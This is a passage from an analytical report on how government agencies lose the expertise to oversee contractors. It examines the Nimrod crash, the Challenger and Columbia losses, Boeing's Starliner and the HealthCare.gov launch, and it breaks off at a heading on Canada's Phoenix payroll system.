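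GAO chose the three sites for particular reasons, so they may not be typical. Other parts of the department had taken the problem more seriously. Its separate Office of Enterprise Assessments published criteria for reviewing contractors' systems in *EA CRAD, Contractor Assurance System* (2026), and the department accepted all of GAO's recommendations. GAO also did not compare the current staff with an earlier, more expert one. Its findings show that paperwork can reassure a buyer that is short of expertise. But officials openly described the shortage, so the findings do not show that the paperwork kept anyone from noticing it.

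### Unread, misjudged or ignored

The Nimrod case only partly fits the paperwork explanation, because the failure was mainly one of will, or at least of attention. BAE's managers concealed the gaps at the meetings, but the company's reports listed H73 as open and unclassified. Even a reader without engineering training could have seen that much of the analysis was unfinished. QinetiQ was a technology company and presumably employed people who could judge a fire hazard, but its representatives signed without reading the reports.

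The paperwork helps explain why reading seemed unnecessary. If three reviewers each independently catch 80 percent of serious faults, fewer than 1 percent get past all three. If two of them sign only because the third has, 20 percent get through, although the file still holds three signatures. On the Nimrod, one of the three parties was the contractor whose work was under review, and neither of the others had checked it properly.

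Skill may have mattered more afterward, when the project team assessed H73 and rated it tolerable, because better engineers might have recognized the danger. But Haddon-Cave also found that the team's leaders were preoccupied with cutting costs, and even good engineers make mistakes when they are short of time.

It is also hard to show that the RAF's old reviews would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave regarded the 1990s as the high point of the RAF's airworthiness system, but all three design flaws were in the Nimrod by about 1989 and went uncorrected throughout that decade. Witnesses remembered the reviews as rigorous, but their memories do not show how often the reviews caught flaws. In fairness, the engineers of the 1990s may never have had to examine the duct for a safety case, since safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft only in 2002.

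Haddon-Cave believed that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but it is one lawyer's judgment, made after the fire, when it was clear where to look. Pennington noted in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review lacked the legal powers of a public inquiry and borrowed some staff from the ministry, though he did not doubt its independence.

The ministry's own documents did record the loss of expertise. In 1998 a review team warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, and officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The logistics organization's 2002 safety report mentioned "an ever decreasing pool of suitably qualified and experienced personnel". These warnings fit the ignored-warnings explanation better, and Haddon-Cave saw parallels with NASA's loss of two space shuttles. But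 nobody had measured how many hazards the remaining staff would miss, so it was easy to report a shortage of experts and still conclude that the aircraft were safe.

The paperwork explanation therefore works best alongside one of the others. It can explain why managers do not look for a problem, but not why they look and miss it, or see it and do nothing. Some government IT projects that failed at launch also had reassuring status reports, and the same question applies to them: whether managers did not look, missed the problem, or saw it and did nothing.

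### The case for keeping documents

A conversation between two engineers may be a better review than any form, but it leaves no record for a third engineer to check. In its guidance on safety cases, the Ministry of Defence (2007) wanted important safety information "preserved in a traceable way". After the Nimrod accident, most of the wreckage was gone, but Haddon-Cave could still establish from the reports that BAE had left H73 open. At Hanford, the contractor found the 13 badly closed issues by reviewing its own records.

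Haddon-Cave himself had recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them "invaluable". He wanted them short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted the ministry and the armed services, rather than contractors, to write them. That would take more of the buyer's staff time, but its engineers would have to think through the hazards themselves and would probably learn more than from reading a contractor's report.

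Good records also make old work easier to recheck, as long as the buyer still has someone who can do it. Officials at the Energy Department's cleanup office told GAO that they expect to rely more on contractors' assurance systems, partly because the office is short of staff.

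## Third explanation: people inside noticed and were not heeded

The ignored-warnings explanation fits the RAF's Nimrod force, where officials dismissed a review team's concerns about declining experience. Managers can disregard such a warning without being dishonest. The engineer who notices the loss seldom controls the budget. She can tell her manager that the remaining staff will probably miss more faults, but not which faults, or when one will cause an accident. The manager must weigh that warning against a saving he can calculate. He has probably heard similar warnings before earlier cuts, and if no accident followed, he has some reason to discount this one.

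The best-documented case is NASA's Space Shuttle program, which lost two Shuttles and 14 astronauts. Before each accident, engineers raised concerns that managers overruled or never heard.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts a presidential commission's finding that the joint had repeatedly behaved in ways its designers did not expect, and that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had come to see this as an acceptable risk.

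The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nine years on a book about the launch decision. In testimony to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), she described what happened as the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept departures from what a design or rule allows because earlier ones did no obvious harm. She rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

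The designers had predicted no damage to the O-rings. When an early flight came back with some, engineers analyzed it thoroughly and concluded that it did not threaten the Shuttle. They accepted more damage on later flights, again after analysis. The evidence was confusing because a flight with damage might be followed by one with none. By the year before the accident, O-rings had eroded on seven of nine flights, and erosion looked routine.

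In January 1985 a Shuttle took off after three nights on the launch pad at around 20°F. An engineer who inspected the boosters afterward found the grease around the O-rings charred black. Hot gas had passed the first O-ring and reached its backup for the first time. He suspected the cold but could not prove it, because even a piece of lint could cause similar damage. His colleagues thought such weather very unlikely to return to Florida soon, so nobody hurried to collect data on temperature.

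A year later, forecasters expected a record low for Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching in a teleconference the night before, and one said the cold was "away from goodness in our data base". In NASA's engineering culture, an argument needed numbers, so the others treated this as an emotional one, and NASA's managers went ahead. Some people on the call had relevant information but kept quiet because they had not seen the latest data, the subject was not their specialty, or they trusted the people in charge.

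The lost-skill explanation does not fit this case well. Skilled engineers had studied the O-rings closely, and the contractor's own staff warned NASA, the buyer. But according to the presidential commission, NASA had required the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. An engineer with a well-founded suspicion but little data could not prove that.

### From oversight to insight

The same process can weaken oversight when an agency cuts some inspections, nothing goes wrong, and it cuts more. NASA had strengthened its safety organization after Challenger, but the Shuttle program's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in the 1990s. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a single main contractor and much less NASA oversight.

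On October 1, 1996, NASA signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a company Lockheed Martin and Rockwell had formed to bid for the work. The contractor could keep 35 percent of any savings, but it had to meet safety targets before it could earn performance fees.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes NASA's contract with United Space Alliance as a move from oversight to insight. The company would oversee production and safety, while NASA monitored its work through reviews and metrics. The change eliminated tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced ones took over monitoring the contract, and NASA came to depend on contractors for technical support. NASA later used the same approach for Boeing's Starliner capsule.

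NASA cut government inspections by more than 80 percent at the Kennedy Space Center, where workers prepared the Shuttles for launch, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engines, boosters and fuel tank, government inspections fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Contractors' own inspections there fell too, from 821,000 to 461,000.

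NASA's staffing records, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published, show how many people worked on the Shuttle:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants at Johnson Space Center | 1,330 | 1,076 | 738 |
| Civil servants at Kennedy | 1,373 | 932 | 615 |
| Civil servants at Marshall | 874 | 523 | 337 |
| Civil servants at headquarters | 120 | 32 | 12 |
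| All civil servants, including smaller sites | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,718 |
| Contractor employees | 26,310 | 21,029 | 15,744 |

The number of civil servants fell by 55 percent and the number of contractor employees by 40 percent, so the ratio of contractor employees to civil servants rose from about seven to one in 1993 to about nine to one in 2002. More than half of the civil-service cuts came before the contract, so the contract cannot explain all of the loss. The fall at headquarters also looks worse than it was, because NASA moved management of the program to the Johnson Space Center in Houston in 1996.

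### Warnings and reassurance, 1995 to 2000

People inside NASA objected to these changes before NASA made them. In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that the cuts were the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. He explained that contractor and government engineers at Kennedy had always checked each other's work, and that NASA now wanted to save money by removing the second check. Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, later threatened to resign over cuts to civil servants, especially those who worked on safety.

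NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, had already heard the claim that budget cuts would make the Shuttle less safe, and in 1994 he called it "a bunch of crap". A review that year by the National Academy of Public Administration gave him some support. It found that NASA had made its early savings mainly through greater efficiency, without much effect on the basic program.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after a fatal fire in 1967, changed its position. In May 1995 it said that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In November 1996, after a comprehensive review of the new contract, it concluded that the streamlining had not inadvertently created unacceptable risks.

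The panel may have been right at the time. NASA had signed the contract only weeks earlier, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the contract's effects did not become apparent for years. A single early review is a poor way to detect a gradual loss, even with good reviewers, and a favorable verdict can keep reassuring managers after conditions have changed.

On a July 1999 flight of the shuttle Columbia, a loose pin ruptured cooling tubes in one engine, and a short circuit shut down two engine controllers. Backup controllers took over and the crew returned safely. The faults prompted Goldin to appoint an independent team under Harry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, whom he told to investigate as thoroughly as possible.

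McDonald's team reported in March 2000 that budget and staff cuts were eroding the procedures and training that had made the Shuttle safer. In some important technical areas, NASA had only one expert left. The team wanted NASA to hire more of its own staff rather than contractors, and to turn its safety organization from a "safety auditor" back into an independent overseer.

The team also objected to how people at NASA reasoned about past success. In testimony in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003), McDonald said that people seemed to think the risk was lower after 20 flights than after one, even if nobody had made the Shuttle any safer. If weaker oversight doubled the chance of losing a Shuttle from 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 50, the chance of 25 safe flights in a row would fall only from 78 percent to 60 percent. A manager who has seen 25 safe flights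 therefore has very little evidence that the cuts did no harm.

NASA did respond. McDonald testified that it hired 100 inspectors at Kennedy before the team submitted its report, and on the day the report was released it announced that it would hire 800 more civil servants. But NASA's staffing records show that the number of civil servants working on the Shuttle at Kennedy barely changed, from 613 in 1999, before the warning, to 615 in 2002. Perhaps the new employees joined other programs or replaced people who were leaving. NASA set out to rebuild its in-house expertise again in 2026.

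The team had made more than 120 recommendations. The Shuttle program accepted some, put off others for lack of time or money, and disputed the rest. McDonald thought the program had ignored the team's evidence in some of its replies, though he conceded that the team had probably misunderstood some of the program's procedures. The two sides reached what he called an "impasse", and he asked that another independent team later check what NASA had done.

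GAO called NASA's contract management ineffective days before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to Government Executive's *Report spawns rethinking about NASA's reliance on contractors*. NASA was then spending 87 percent of its $15 billion budget on contracts.

### Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had breached the wing's heat protection. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, superheated air entered the wing and melted its aluminum structure. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

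Foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece struck a booster during the launch of Atlantis. At the review before the next flight, managers restated earlier arguments for accepting foam loss, and nobody challenged them. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team went back to that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

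The engineers assessing the damage asked for better images of the wing. Program managers refused because they believed the strike was only a maintenance matter, although nobody had yet analyzed it. The engineers then had to prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand for proof the night before Challenger's launch.

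Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center and Langley Research Center exchanged worried e-mails about the foam, but none reached the mission management team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this on distance and rank. Vaughan notes that one of the engineers later explained, "We didn't have the data." A 40-minute briefing on the damage was cut to a three-minute item at the management team's meeting. Some managers later said that they could not have saved the crew anyway, but they had reached that view without studying the question.

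### What NASA's managers believed

Garcia, Bridges and McDonald's team all knew that NASA's oversight was weakening, and they told people who could have acted. Lost skill alone cannot explain this, because enough skill survived inside NASA for several people to notice.

But managers seem to have believed the remaining staff were good enough. On March 6, 2003, 33 days after the accident, Johnson's director, Jefferson Howell, told the board he was "very confident" that the center had enough skilled civil servants to oversee its contractors. His main concern was that many of them would soon retire. In their first briefings to the board, NASA officials described a safety culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board concluded that the briefings "did not reflect reality".

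This gives the lost-skill explanation limited support. Officials whose agency is under investigation have a reason to describe it favorably. Vaughan did think people at NASA sincerely believed in their safety culture. But even an excellent engineer can misjudge whether her junior colleagues feel free to speak up, so the mistake need not come from a lack of technical skill.

The managers also had misleading records. At Kennedy, quality managers discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting a contractor's work and told them to help fix it instead, which left no record of the fault. From October 2000 through March 2003, inspectors recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, or about one in 7,000. Inspectors and technicians told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they doubted this figure. They knew about faults that managers would never find in the statistics, so the paperwork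 explanation and the ignored-warnings explanation both apply here. The board considered Kennedy's inspection problems serious but unrelated to the loss of Columbia.

It is harder to show that the loss of in-house expertise caused the accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that combining the contracts had by itself added technical risk, although the transfer of responsibilities had made communication harder. But in an article by Warwick, board member John Logsdon called it "a mistake" to hand operations to a contractor and back away from safety oversight. Still, NASA had many more engineers of its own when it started to accept foam strikes, long before the 1996 contract, and when it lost Challenger.

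Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Large organizations produce many warnings, and after an accident investigators focus on the ones that came true. A fair test would also count the equally serious warnings that came to nothing. The engineers who asked for images had a specific worry and a cheap way to check it, so managers had little excuse for refusing them. Garcia and McDonald's team were asking for something much more expensive, and they could not say how many more faults NASA would miss without it, because nobody had measured that, just as nobody had in the RAF.

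### How thin expertise weakens a warning

The lost-skill and ignored-warnings explanations overlap, because a useful warning requires one person who can recognize a fault and another who can understand why it matters. If each does so 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, 64 percent of faults lead to a warning that someone in authority understands. If cuts halve both rates to 40 percent, that share falls by three-quarters, to 16 percent. The manager may take the drop in warnings as a good sign.

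Vaughan told the board that cutting safety staff removes the outsiders who might spot a problem that insiders have come to accept. NASA's safety staff took part in the main discussions during Columbia's last flight but were largely silent. Their organization depended on the Shuttle program for money and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own, and the program manager's own safety staff consisted of one person. Safety staff could either approve the program's work without really checking it or argue in meetings against people who nearly always had more information.

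Contractors can lose expertise too, and a buyer with few engineers will find this hard to notice. NASA relied on engineers at Boeing to estimate the damage to Columbia with a computer model called Crater. A team in Huntington Beach, California, had always done these analyses, but Boeing was moving the work to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers wanted to relocate. In October 2002 the Shuttle program's own risk assessment predicted that the move would make missions riskier through the end of 2003. NASA and United Space Alliance drew up a plan to manage the transition but did not fully carry it out, and the replacements received uneven training.

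Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers used Crater without guidance from California. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and the engineers misinterpreted the results. They noted that the foam was far outside the range of the test data, but only in the last line of a slide whose title suggested that the model erred on the side of caution. An experienced reader might have seen that the last line undermined everything above it. Nobody at NASA or in Boeing's Houston office called the engineers in Huntington Beach, who could have explained the model's limits.

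## The opposing view: a buyer can manage without engineers of its own

The three explanations all assume that a buyer needs people who can check a contractor's engineering. The opposing view is that it mostly needs people who can choose a good contractor and enforce a good contract. If that is right, an agency that lets its engineers go may have no important loss to notice, because it can manage without their skills.

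### Kelman's case for contracting skill

Kelman ran federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997 and led the Clinton administration's procurement reforms. He argues that a government that buys computers, schooling or job training doesn't need to know how to produce them. It has to develop a business strategy, which means specifying what it wants and choosing the type of contract and the incentives, then select the right supplier and administer the contract. In his view, these skills differ from a producer's.

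He did not think contracting was easy, or that an agency could stop worrying about work it had contracted out. When he wrote, contracts took up 46 percent of the Defense Department's budget, 78 percent of NASA's and 94 percent of the Energy Department's. He wanted the leaders of such agencies to treat contracting as a core competence instead of leaving it to administrators, as they traditionally had.

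Kelman complained mainly that rules left officials too little room for judgment. The federal procurement regulation ran to about 1,900 pages, and the Defense Department's supplement added more than 1,800. Officials often bought from the lowest bidder and ignored how suppliers had performed before, although no law or regulation required this. Many of the rules existed mainly to prevent abuse, and Kelman doubted that they usually led to good purchases. The reformers cut back the rules and told officials to use initiative and sound business judgment.

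Engineers also cost money. In the earlier example, reviewers who catch 80 percent of 20 serious faults find 12 more a year than reviewers who catch 20 percent. If the better reviewers cost an extra $3 million a year, they pay for themselves only if a missed fault costs the buyer more than $250,000 on average. A fault in office software may well cost less, and under a fixed-price contract the supplier may have to pay for the repair. An agency that did this calculation and cut its engineers would have made a sensible choice, but the calculation requires some idea of both detection rates.

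The strong form of the view that a buyer can manage without its own engineers goes further than Kelman, who did not claim that contracting staff could specify and supervise work alone. Both tasks are on the British nuclear regulator's list of what an intelligent customer must do, and specifying how hot a thruster may get requires some knowledge of thrusters. Computers are also more like the pencils in Kettl's contrast than the submarines.

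Kelman acknowledged that the reformers had largely ignored contract administration, apart from reducing some oversight of contractors. That is the stage at which a buyer would find faults in the work.

### Total system performance responsibility

The Defense Department tried something close to the strong form in the 1990s. Under a policy called total system performance responsibility, a prime contractor took charge of making an entire system work, and the government largely stopped directing the design. Officials hoped to save money on reviews and reporting, and the contractor would have nobody else to blame. The Air Force used this approach for the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that detect missile launches. The program became notorious for delays and rising costs.

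In 2003 a joint panel of the Defense Science Board and the Air Force's scientific advisers, led by the aerospace executive Thomas Young, reviewed how the government bought military and intelligence satellites. It found that the government's ability to lead and manage these programs had seriously eroded. The panel blamed this partly on total system performance responsibility, which had weakened the government's program managers and replaced oversight with insight. NASA was making much the same change on the Shuttle in those years.

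However, the Young panel also found that officials had put cost ahead of mission success, based budgets on unrealistically low estimates and let requirements grow out of control. These mistakes could have wrecked a program even if the government had kept all its engineers. They are also partly contracting mistakes, and Kelman wanted agencies to get better at contracting.

### Two capsules under similar contracts

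NASA's Commercial Crew Program allows a better comparison, because two companies built spacecraft for the same buyer under similar terms. After NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had to rely on Russian spacecraft to take astronauts to the International Space Station. It decided to buy rides from American companies that would own their vehicles. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the NASA inspector general's summary of an audit released on June 30, 2026.

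NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule in 2020. By September 30, 2026, it had flown 12 crewed missions to the International Space Station, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). NASA will probably not certify Boeing's capsule, Starliner, before 2027.

*Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter from NASA's administrator to its staff, recounts Starliner's troubles. On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a timing error made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much, and it could not reach the International Space Station. In August 2021, 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system stuck shut during a launch countdown. The second uncrewed flight reached the station in May 2022 but lost three thrusters on the way.

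On June 5, 2024, NASA launched astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on Starliner. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew got four working again and docked. After months of tests, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes investigators' finding that another thruster failed during the return, and that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

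### What NASA did not know, could not ask and did not request

On February 19, 2026, NASA released a 311-page investigation of the flight. The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach, poor systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture in NASA's program that put too much weight on having two successful suppliers.

Isaacman wrote that design compromises and inadequate hardware qualification "extended beyond NASA's complete understanding". Qualification means showing that a part works in the conditions it will face. In *NASA on Starliner*, a blog post that criticizes the investigation, Zimmerman quotes its finding that NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases". The teams also could not insist that Boeing resolve the comments they did submit. The investigators traced these limits to the program's guiding documents and a Space Act Agreement,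 a type of deal NASA makes outside the usual procurement rules.

NASA had a limited contractual right to data from Boeing's flight-simulator training, but the inspector general found that the agency had not used this right and so had not fully analyzed the failures in the simulations. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, reports that the data would probably have helped NASA protect the crew.

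NASA also knew about the danger to the thrusters. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. According to The Space Review, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Isaacman described heavy pressure to launch. NASA had scheduled more than 30 launch attempts, and witnesses often said that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

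NASA and Boeing had investigated the earlier flights, but they often stopped at the immediate cause of a failure or accepted the failure as unexplained. In some cases they got even the immediate cause wrong because they had not followed the data far enough. They also overlooked a design flaw from early development until shortly before the crewed flight. According to a passage of the report that a reader quoted under Zimmerman's post, the propulsion system lacked the required backup for the burns that bring the capsule out of orbit.

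| What happened | Most likely failing | Other possibility |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's engineers could not comment during key design phases | Access and authority | None likely, since the agreements barred them |
| NASA did not request the simulator data | Will | Skill, if staff did not see why the data mattered |
| NASA accepted the heat risk to the thrusters | Will | Skill, if staff misjudged the danger |
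| NASA and Boeing misdiagnosed earlier failures | Skill | Will, if they were in a hurry to fly again |
| NASA overlooked the missing backup for years | Skill | Access, if Boeing had not shared the design |

So the case gives more direct evidence that NASA lacked access and will than that it lacked skill. But poor access can also lead to poor skill. Isaacman concluded that NASA's approach had left it without enough "systems knowledge" to certify the spacecraft with confidence. An engineer who knows a great deal about propulsion may still be unable to judge a particular capsule if she did not follow its design.

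NASA still had enough skill in 2024 to make the most important decision of the Starliner flight. Some people told investigators that NASA seemed to have to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand before Challenger's launch. One person in the Starliner investigation compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Even so, NASA tested the thrusters, weighed the results and kept its astronauts off the capsule. A buyer without engineers would have had to rely largely on Boeing's analysis, or refuse to use the capsule without knowing how dangerous it was. This is probably the best evidence against the strong form of the view that a buyer can manage without its own engineers.

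### A bad supplier or a blind buyer

Zimmerman thinks the problem was Boeing, because SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works. He wants NASA to stop buying from companies that do bad work, and warns that closer supervision would drive away the good ones.

The contracts did protect NASA in some ways. Boeing has absorbed most of the extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Because NASA had hired two companies, it also had another American spacecraft to bring Wilmore and Williams home. An audit by the inspector general credited NASA with managing its commercial contracts for lunar landers effectively, though it raised concerns about the safety of their crews, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*.

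But a buyer that relies on good suppliers has to be able to recognize them. The inspector general found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience in spaceflight and was using components that had already flown. Kelman had criticized the old procurement system for ignoring past performance, but in this case a strong record led NASA to trust the company that went on to do worse. NASA learned of many of Starliner's problems only in flight, the last time with two people on board.

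Competition is also hard to sustain when few companies can do the work. In 2022 NASA hired Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace as competing suppliers of new spacesuits, but two years later it agreed to let Collins drop out, leaving one supplier. With Starliner, the wish to keep a second supplier became a reason to accept more risk. NASA conceded in its statement on the investigation that this wish had influenced engineering decisions, especially during and after the flight.

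The alternative to Zimmerman's reading is that NASA was as bad at spotting faults in Dragon as in Starliner, and that SpaceX made fewer serious ones. Dragon's safety record cannot rule this out. If NASA had missed a fault with a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster on each flight, the chance of 12 safe flights in a row would still be 78 percent.

But NASA may have treated the two companies differently. Isaacman wrote that it had applied insight and oversight inconsistently. If NASA trusted Boeing because of the company's experience, it may have watched SpaceX more closely. Another comment under Zimmerman's post summarizes a 2019 interview in which SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that NASA had required safety improvements to the engines and helium tanks of the rocket that launches Dragon. If those changes removed real dangers, NASA's engineers deserve some of the credit for SpaceX's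 success.

NASA's expertise did not always help. Shotwell also said that both companies had relied on an assumption about parachute loads that NASA had carried over from the Apollo program. The assumption proved wrong, and the parachute problems delayed SpaceX by as much as 18 months. In April 2019 a Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand. SpaceX had serious faults to fix too, but fixed them before it carried astronauts.

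Boeing's poor engineering can explain why the thrusters failed, but not NASA's decision to put two people on a capsule whose thrusters it knew might overheat.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Records of the faults in both capsules could show how well NASA's reviewers could detect them. Suppose SpaceX's engineers found 40 serious faults in Dragon, and NASA's reviewers, without seeing SpaceX's list, found 30 of them. That would suggest a detection rate of about 75 percent. If they found only 8, the rate would be about 20 percent, and SpaceX's good work would have hidden NASA's weakness as a buyer.

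The same count for Starliner would show whether the reviewers did worse with Boeing. If they caught most of the faults in both capsules, the main problem was Boeing, along with NASA's willingness to launch anyway. If they caught few in either, NASA's reviews were weak for both companies. If they caught most of Dragon's faults but few of Starliner's, that would suggest that closer attention or better access to SpaceX had made the difference.

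These estimates would probably overstate how well NASA finds faults. Both groups are likely to find the easy faults, and reviewers often hear about a fault from the contractor before they could have found it themselves. An independent team could avoid the second problem by rechecking a sample of the work that NASA accepted when it certified Dragon. It would also have to record which documents NASA had received at the time, so that it did not mistake a lack of access for a lack of skill.

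Even a clear answer would cover only two spacecraft. Researchers have to compare many contracts to learn whether in-house skill generally makes projects cheaper or faster.

NASA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, according to Howell. One was to delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified, which is the kind of remedy a good contract manager would choose. Others were to give NASA access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes and to focus hiring on critical skills. Isaacman had already ordered NASA in February 2026 to rebuild its in-house expertise. In May, NASA also ordered between three and six more crewed flights from SpaceX, Zimmerman reports in *NASA's IG* (2026). But it kept working with Boeing, and in September the two were preparing to launch Starliner without a crew in December or January, according to CBS News' *NASA plans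 unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026).

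## Who knew what before failed government IT launches

An IT system that is not ready usually fails within days of its launch, whereas a fault in a spacecraft can stay hidden for several flights. The e-mails, test results and minutes from before the launch still exist when the system fails, and most of the people who wrote them can give evidence. Investigators can therefore often find out who knew that the system would not work, and the three explanations make different predictions about that.

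If an agency launches a failing system because it has lost the expertise to judge it, nobody there would have known beforehand that the system was unready, and the records should show sincere confidence and few warnings. In a weaker version of this explanation, outsiders or junior staff saw the trouble, but the people in charge knew too little to understand their warnings.

If the paperwork explanation is right, status reports should have looked good while the evidence of trouble sat in files that managers had no reason to open. If the ignored-warnings explanation is right, there should be written warnings that the people who decided to launch either read before going ahead or never saw because their subordinates withheld them.

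The do-without view also predicts that agencies with failed launches made contracting mistakes, such as choosing the wrong type of contract or managing it badly, and that a good contract manager could have hired outsiders to test the system.

These predictions are about systems that were not ready, and only indirectly about the loss of expertise. If an agency's staff can see that a system will fail, the agency still has at least some ability to oversee the work, even if it launches the system anyway.

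### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the US government to run an online health insurance market for every state that did not build its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two federal health programs in its name, took over the project in January 2011. CMS opened the website, HealthCare.gov, on October 1, 2013. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

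The Office of Inspector General (2017) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to find out what had gone wrong. It concluded that the most serious problem was a lack of clear leadership. CMS staff named four different divisions when asked which one had led the project.

A system with several builders also needs an integrator, someone responsible for making the parts work together. CGI Federal built the core of the marketplace, while QSSI built the system for creating accounts and a hub that checked people's details with other agencies. An adviser recommended hiring an integrator, but CMS's technical leaders believed CMS was already doing the job. Staff and contractors later said that few people at CMS had the experience to integrate a project of this size, and that its leaders had not seen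 the need to define the role.

The best evidence for the lost-skill explanation in this case is that CMS apparently knew too little about integration to notice that nobody was doing it properly. As a result, the account system became a bottleneck on launch day. QSSI said it had not known that every visitor would need an account, because it expected a planned shopping tool to let people look at plans without one. CMS officials later confirmed that the tool would have required an account anyway. A good integrator would probably have caught the misunderstanding.

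However, CMS had probably never had this skill, so it is not a clear case of loss. It had decades of experience with large health programs, but the marketplace was bigger and more complex than its earlier launches. It also made little use of its own technical staff. Until August 2013, only 51 CMS employees were working on the marketplace. The agency's chief technology officer, its chief information officer and most of its information services staff did not help develop the website. CMS then assigned 60 more people two months before the launch, but some of those involved felt it was too late for newcomers to learn the project.

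Many people saw the trouble coming. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 18 detailed written warnings to senior leaders or project managers between July 2011 and July 2013. A technical adviser wrote six reports for CMS's administrator and other leaders in 2012. The consulting firm TurningPoint Global Solutions wrote 11 more, and in February 2013 it found many defects in CGI Federal's code. The health secretary also hired McKinsey to review the project.

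CMS did not circulate these warnings widely. Only technical staff received TurningPoint's reports, and only senior officials received McKinsey's recommendations. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, did not know what McKinsey had found. As the launch approached, technical staff began to hold back bad news because they thought they would succeed in the end and were too busy to answer executives' questions. Negative reports had become so common that they no longer alarmed anyone.

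A month before the launch, CMS asked for a live demonstration of the online application, and CGI Federal showed pictures of the software instead. One CMS technical official compared this to test-driving a Ferrari by looking at photographs. CGI Federal later gave two successful live demonstrations, and the agency's leaders did not take the earlier failure as a sign that the whole marketplace was in trouble. An official in the policy office said senior officials sat in meetings unaware of "an enormous fire burning behind them".

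CMS never finished testing the system end to end, by following an application through every part, because the parts arrived too late. On September 24 its chief information security officer objected that security testing was incomplete. Two days later a limited test showed that the website could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, so CMS asked a contractor to double the computing capacity within 72 hours. On September 27 the administrator signed a six-month authorization to operate the core system, on condition that CMS finish the security tests later. On September 29 the administrator wrote to the US chief technology officer that the website would be ready.

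CMS's leaders never seriously discussed a delay. Some staff and contractors thought the law required the website to open on October 1, but the law required only that insurance coverage begin by January 1, 2014. Others remembered that CMS had launched the website for Medicare's drug benefit three weeks late and fixed its problems quickly. One official recalled a sense that major projects were always like this. After several rough launches that ended well, people have some reason to discount warnings about the next one, much as NASA managers did after each safe Shuttle flight.

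Nobody noticed some of the faults before launch. CMS found afterward that for some operations the software queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries would have been enough. Better engineers might have caught this earlier, but the same engineers might also have caught it if they'd had a finished system and a few weeks to test it.

CMS and its contractors got the website working for many people within two months. By early 2014, the estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million, and CGI Federal's contract had grown from $58 million to $207 million.

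### Canada's Phoenix payroll

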